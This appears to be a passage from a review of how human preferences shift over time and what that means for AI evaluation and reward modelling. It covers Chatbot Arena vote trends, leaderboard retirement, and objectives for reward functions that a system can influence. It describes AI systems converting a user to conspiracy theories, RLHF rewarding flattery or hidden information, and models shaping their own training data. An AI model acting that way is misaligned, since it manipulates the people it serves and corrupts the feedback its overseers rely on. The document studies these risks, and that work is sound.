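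Training a model on one session and testing it on later ones gives more direct evidence of drift, because the model's estimation noise is fixed. If the paper's fitted trend uses natural logarithms, the error of first-session models rose from about 27% after 10 further comparisons to 31% after 240 for the least stable group, and from about 15% to 17% for the most stable group. Preferences may therefore have changed a little over roughly a week, but random answers caused much more of the error.

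People may also revise a judgment because they learn something. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations, then asked again after related events such as a travel booking. In 71 follow-ups over two weeks, ratings of trust changed, mostly downwards, and participants often said they had checked the answer in the meantime. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because the result was only just significant ($p=0.045$) and, with six qualities rated, one such result could easily arise by chance.

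### Harsher verdicts on unchanged chatbots

Votes on Chatbot Arena cover a longer period. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and can choose either one, call a tie or say that both are bad. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in each of fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

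A changing mix of voters cannot fully explain the rise in "both are bad" votes. Among voters followed for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68. Newcomers were also harsher, with the share of "both are bad" in first recorded votes rising by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.

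Harder questions are a more serious alternative explanation, because the log contains no text. Controlling for language, topic, recorded difficulty and conversation length reduced the trend only to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 for easy English prompts in single-question conversations. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but voters could have asked for things that the recorded labels don't capture.

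The models on the site improved greatly over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rose as AI improved. Closer scrutiny of the answers would also make voters harder to satisfy, and their data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

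### Why a comparison model misses the change

In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a voter sees qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a threshold $r$. The voter rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_a,q_b)<r,$$

and otherwise chooses the better one. A rise in $r$ affects both answers equally, so in a Bradley–Terry model it cancels like any other common shift.

Suppose that out of 100 votes on a pair, 40 favour the stronger model, 20 favour the weaker one, 20 are ties and 20 reject both. After five months of change at the measured rate, 29 reject both. If the nine extra rejections replace votes for the two models in proportion to their totals, the stronger model now gets 34 votes and the weaker one 17. The stronger model still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, so the estimated score difference stays at $\log 2\approx0.69$.

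The Arena votes followed this pattern in 2024, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points after May 2023, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. In those first months, few people voted, and they compared only a small set of models. The 2024 result does not show that every preference between two models stayed the same, because pairs that moved in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average.

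Rising standards can look like drift in the scores, depending on how rejected pairs are counted. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. If "both are bad" votes count as ties, as they do in Chen and colleagues' ratings, the score difference in the example falls from 0.41 to 0.34. The models then seem to have converged, although voters who choose between them still favour the stronger one two to one.

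### Training labels that mix standards

The same problem arises when developers turn absolute judgments into preference pairs. Suppose people accept responses of a certain quality 84.5% of the time in 2023 and 76.7% in 2024. A developer pairs one such response from each year and, when the labels differ, marks the accepted one as preferred. The 2023 response wins 62% of these pairs, although the two are equally good. A reward model trained on them would learn to favour features that were more common in 2023.

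Comparing responses side by side on the same date avoids this error. Adding a single date to each pair described above would not be enough, because each pair combines labels from two dates. The developer needs to know when someone gave each label and whether it was a relative choice or an absolute verdict.

### Correcting the trend with frozen references

Models that never change can serve as a reference for absolute verdicts. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more:

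1. They set aside every pair that included the model under test.
2. They used the other frozen pairs to estimate how much the "both are bad" share had changed by each month.
3. They subtracted those monthly changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

If the reference share rises from 15% to 23% while a model's own share rises from 18% to 25%, the model's corrected share falls by 1 point. Before correction, seventeen of the eighteen models seemed to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

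The correction removes a shared change without identifying its cause. Frozen models still answer new prompts, so their rejection rate would also rise if the questions got harder. A stricter reference would keep the prompts and answers fixed as well. Comparing judgments of the same saved answers from different months could then reveal a change in standards that does not depend on what visitors ask.

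### Changing questions and retired models

The prompts on Arena have changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024 and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Arena also stops showing old models. In spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models hardly appeared in battles any more, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

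The paper's simulation of this situation, described earlier, has four models, A to D, with fixed win rates on each task. Model D leaves halfway through, but neither the judges nor the models themselves change.

The paper's win rates make it possible to calculate the expected rankings. For simplicity, suppose that the tasks switch completely at the halfway point and that all remaining pairs meet equally often:

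| Battles used | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| First task only | B, C, A, D |
| Second task only | A, D, B, C |
| Both tasks, all models stay | A, B, D, C |
| Both tasks, D leaves halfway | B, A, C, D |

When D leaves, B moves above A and C moves above D, as the paper also found. D finishes last because it competed only on the task it was bad at, although it would rank second on the current task. The swap between A and B is less certain because, with all four models present, A wins 57.5% of its battles and B wins 55.8%, counting ties as half a win, and a gap that small could reverse by chance in 2,000 battles.

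If A and D both stayed, a dynamic model would show their scores rising as the tasks changed. The rise would correctly reflect the current mix of questions, but it would not mean that people's tastes had changed, and separate scores for each task would stay flat. Because D left, the data contain none of its battles on the second task, so no choice of bandwidth could recover its performance there.

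A second simulation kept the skills of seven models fixed and changed only which pairs met. The estimated ranking matched the true order after 2,000 battles when every pair met, but the four weakest models came out in the wrong order when only a sparse set of pairs did. On a real leaderboard, changing which pairs meet could therefore reorder the models even if their skills, people's preferences and the questions stayed the same.

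Real votes show another way this can happen. Bakshi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes between them, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. One score per model cannot match both rates, so the fitted gap between the two depends on how often they are compared. They also found that votes between versions of one model were generally 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. Fitting new scores every week only lowered this factor to 1.36, so drifting scores do not explain it.

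### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's other claims, especially about private testing and the share of data that goes to open models. It does not discuss the retirement simulation, but it promises clearer rules on retirement and a label for retired models.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 allowed the site to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series, or if more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. Under the policy, LMArena would publish a list of retired models from June and all votes behind the public leaderboard from July. With those votes, outsiders can test how much the ranking depends on retired models. They cannot fully separate changes in prompts from changes in preferences, because the policy states only that LMArena may share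 a portion of the prompts and answers.

In September 2025, LMArena added a "preliminary" tag for models first tested anonymously, noting in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that scores may shift as prompts and votes change. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, still allows it to retire models and keeps the public list. These measures make changing conditions easier to see, but they don't provide new comparisons for retired models.

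### What a dataset needs to record

A winner, a loser and a date are not enough to separate the four causes. These additional records would help:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A lasting, anonymous identifier for each judge | Comparing people with themselves |
| Background of the judges and how the project recruited them | Adjusting for a changing panel |
| The full prompt and both answers | Holding the question fixed |
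| Exact model versions and settings | Ruling out changes in the models |
| Instructions, interface version and rules for choosing pairs | Finding changes in how people gave or were asked for judgments |
| A forced choice, plus a separate verdict on each answer | Separating preferences from standards |
| What the judge learned between two judgments | Finding reasons for a change |

Chen and colleagues recommend the forced choice with a separate acceptability judgment. The browser extension by Gebreegziabher and colleagues is a working example of the last record. It notes which event prompted a second rating and asks permission before sharing the browsing history between the two ratings.

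The most useful addition is to have people judge the same pair more than once. Some people should judge it twice in one session, others should judge it again months later, and new people should judge it at both dates. The repeats within a session measure chance variation, the repeats months apart show changes in preference, and the new people's judgments show whether the panel has changed. Shuffling the order of the answers makes it harder for people to repeat a remembered choice.

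Detecting a small change takes many repeats. If the probability of choosing A falls from 90% to 81%, two answers from before the change differ 18% of the time, while one from before and one from after differ about 25% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 510 short-gap repeats from before the change and 510 long-gap repeats that span it. A project that collects 100,000 comparisons could include both sets for about 2% of its labelling budget.

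## Which date's preferences a model should be trained on

With enough comparisons, an analyst can estimate the reward function at any date. A developer still has to choose which date's reward function to train a model on, and the comparisons cannot determine that choice.

### One user and five targets

Suppose an assistant answers one question a day for a user whose taste reverses after a month. For the first 30 days, a short answer is worth 2 to the user and a long one 0. For the next 30 days, a short answer is worth 0 and a long one 1. If the assistant has no effect on this change, five possible targets lead to these answers:

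| Target | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Short | Short |
| Latest reward (day 60) | Long | Long |
| Average reward over the 60 days | Short | Short |
| Reward at the moment of each answer | Short | Long |
| Reward the user would endorse on reflection | Depends on the reason for the change | Depends on the reason for the change |

The average favours short answers because the earlier preference was stronger (1 against 0.5). If the new taste lasted, the average would still favour short answers until day 90. The average also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the second month's preference looks weaker only because the user chose half as consistently, the true gap would be 2 in both months, and the average would be tied on day 60.

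Serving the user's reward at the moment of each answer seems a natural choice because it always gives the user what they currently want. For a model released on day 61, this target is the same as the latest reward until the user's preferences change again. It is a weaker choice when the assistant can affect what the user wants.

### Rewards that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this case with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and mood. The system takes an action $a_t$, and the next states follow the probabilities

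$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can be used to score any action, including one the person took in a different cognitive state.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates the conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. He returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing.

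Showing Bob conspiracy theories at each of three steps gives a total reward of $-100+100+100=100$ if each step is scored by his reward function at that moment, while doing nothing gives 30. A system that maximises this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him. If his final reward function is used instead, the system will convert him even over a single step, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100.

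Another example concerns Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which treat the two men as follows:

| Objective | What judges the system's actions | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's reward at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The reward at the end | Converts him | Encourages poetry until the last step |
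| Initial reward | The reward at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Natural shifts | The rewards the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, with no influence on the person's reward allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The current reward, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
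| Privileged | One reward function that the developer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Training on Bob's initial reward protects him only if the developer measures it before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the system will keep him one, and will reconvert him if he recovers. Retraining may not help, because once converted he will ask for more conspiracy content.

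The two objectives that leave both men alone can be too cautious. Diana is tired and does not want a nudge to exercise, but once she is active she is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues give her the same rewards as Bob, so any objective that protects Bob also rules out nudging Diana. We cannot tell from the mathematics alone which influence is welcome.

ParetoUD still allows a system to act when all of a person's possible selves agree. For example, if Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every possible Taylor prefers either career to remaining undecided, the system may encourage either one.

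Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A short horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it can favor clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the horizon ends. In one constructed example, influencing the person is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

### What comparisons reveal about influence

The real-time reward has a further problem when the rewards come from comparisons. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person rates them at 25 and 20. The person prefers doing nothing by 5 points both before and after, yet a system that maximises real-time reward will influence them to reach the higher ratings.

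The extra 20 points raise every option's reward equally, so comparisons cannot identify them, and subtracting them removes the incentive for influence. Whether the real-time objective favours influence can therefore depend entirely on the convention that fixes the level of the reward.

### Where training on the latest data falls

Son and colleagues say their discounted loss is closest to the privileged and initial rewards. They treat present preferences as the most important, so future users will get a model aligned with their past preferences. In the example above, a model trained on day 60 would give long answers, and would keep giving them even if the user's taste reversed again on day 90.

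Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to optimizing the final reward if each step is a token, and the myopic reward if each step is a whole reply. In the token-level view, labelers judge a reply after it has affected them, so training can reward flattery or hiding information. Discounting older labels does not address this, because a recent label from a flattered labeler still gets full weight.

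### When a model shapes its own training data

The error bounds for the discounted likelihood assume that the path of the true reward is fixed in advance. If a deployed model affects people's preferences, that path depends on the model. Low regret at the latest date could then mean that the model has made people easier to satisfy.

Here is an example of how this feedback could work. Suppose that without the model, people would always prefer a detailed answer to a brief one with log-odds of 0.4, or 60% of the time. The model learns its log-odds from people's comparisons, and as people get used to its style, their log-odds become 0.4 plus half of the model's. The first model learns 0.4, which moves people to 0.6. If the developer retrains only on the latest comparisons, the next model learns 0.6 and moves people to 0.7. With repeated retraining, both the model's and people's log-odds approach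 0.8, a 69% preference.

The result depends on how much weight the developer keeps on comparisons from before the first release:

| Weight on comparisons from before release | People's final log-odds | Preference for detail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 66% |
| 0% | 0.80 | 69% |

Discounting old data therefore favours the preference that the model helped to form, even though each new estimate of current preferences is correct. Giving all the data equal weight only delays this, because new comparisons eventually outnumber the old ones.

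The evidence that AI can change people's minds comes mainly from studies of opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. It also cites a study in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. These studies do not show how much a chatbot changes which answers people prefer.

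A strong argument for discounting older comparisons is that they may be outdated, and the preferences they record were not necessarily better. If people now want more detail because their questions have become harder, a model trained on the old comparisons would give them worse answers.

Dated comparisons alone cannot establish whether the model caused the log-odds to rise from 0.4 to 0.8, because an outside trend could have the same effect. A randomly chosen group without access to the model would help separate the two explanations. In the example, the group's log-odds would stay at 0.4 if the model caused the change and rise to 0.8 if an outside trend did. Such a group is hard to maintain once the model is widely used, because people in the group still read text it wrote and talk to people who use it.

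### A simulation of changing social norms

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, of Google DeepMind, studied a different kind of feedback, in which personal assistants hold people back. They simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant. Each user's values are a list of 60 numbers, $V$. The assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of those values, and $E$ is the set of values that works best under current social conditions. Apart from random changes and the influence of neighbours, each step makes these updates:

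$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad M\leftarrow M+\lambda(V-M).$$

The user learns from society at rate $w$, and the assistant learns from the user at rate $\lambda$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards their own past values, though the paper calls it "alignment strength". The simulations vary $\alpha$, both learning rates, the influence of neighbours, and whether $E$ drifts or jumps.

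If $E$ moves at a constant speed, $M$ trails the user by $1/\lambda$ steps. The user then trails $E$ by

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}$$

steps. With the default $w=0.05$, the formula gives:

| Pull $\alpha$ | Assistant's learning rate $\lambda$ | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

In simulations, a stronger pull lowered the users' welfare, but faster learning by the assistant offset much of the harm. The paper proves that under steady drift, for any positive constant pull, a weaker one does better.

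This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because the pull can only draw users towards their past and $E$ is defined as where they should go. In the model, the assistant carries out delegated tasks equally faithfully whatever the value of $\alpha$, so the result is a warning about influence and does not show that an assistant should follow instructions less closely.

After a large jump in $E$, users with $\alpha=0.1$ recovered quickly, while those with $\alpha=0.5$ were still far from the new norms at the end of the run. The second group also kept using their assistants heavily, because they and their assistants still agreed. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and describe the second group as stuck, but their equations imply that it would eventually recover too, only more slowly. With the default learning rates, about 37% of the gap to the new norms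 would remain after 120 steps for $\alpha=0.5$, compared with 6% for $\alpha=0.1$.

The delay is worse if society's norms also respond to people's values. If norms follow people as fast as people follow norms, change proceeds at half the speed at which outside forces drive it when assistants exert no pull, a third when $\alpha=0.1$, and a seventh when $\alpha=0.5$.

The paper's proposed remedy is to weaken the pull while a user is far from the current norms and restore it later. The assistant also has to learn faster during this period, or its outdated estimate will draw the user back. A real assistant could not measure the distance to $E$, so it would need a substitute for it.

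The model also assumes that social change is for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an attachment to older values could protect people against harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights. These assistants never push users towards anything new, so the simulation does not test the loop in which a model amplifies a preference for detail, and its support for fast updating does not carry over to that case.

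### Which changes of mind should count

*Moral Change or Noise?*, the study of choices between kidney patients, asks whether AI should follow a person's earlier preference, their later one, an average of the two or none of these. It argues that the answer depends on why the preference changed. A judgment that develops through experience and reflection should count, while a change due to tiredness or inattention should not.

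For the user who came to prefer long answers, this would mean switching to long answers if short ones had left out things the user needed, but keeping short answers if long ones had merely looked more authoritative. The user's choices could be identical in both cases, so the developer would need to know the reasons for them.

One way to find out is to ask whether the person approves. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew therefore requires approval both before and after the nudge. That rules out Bob's conversion, but it also rules out nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot fully assess some life-changing experiences in advance, so requiring prior approval could block other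 valuable changes too.

Pettigrew has also proposed weighing the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Someone would have to choose the weights, and the values would need a common scale across dates, which pairwise comparisons do not provide.

Another possible target is what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody can collect comparisons from such idealised people, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has a single true reward function.

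People sometimes state in advance which of their preferences should take priority. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Ordinary preference pairs do not record this kind of preference about future preferences. A developer could ask for it directly, but the answers can also change over time, as Alice's did, so the developer would still have to choose which date's answers to use.
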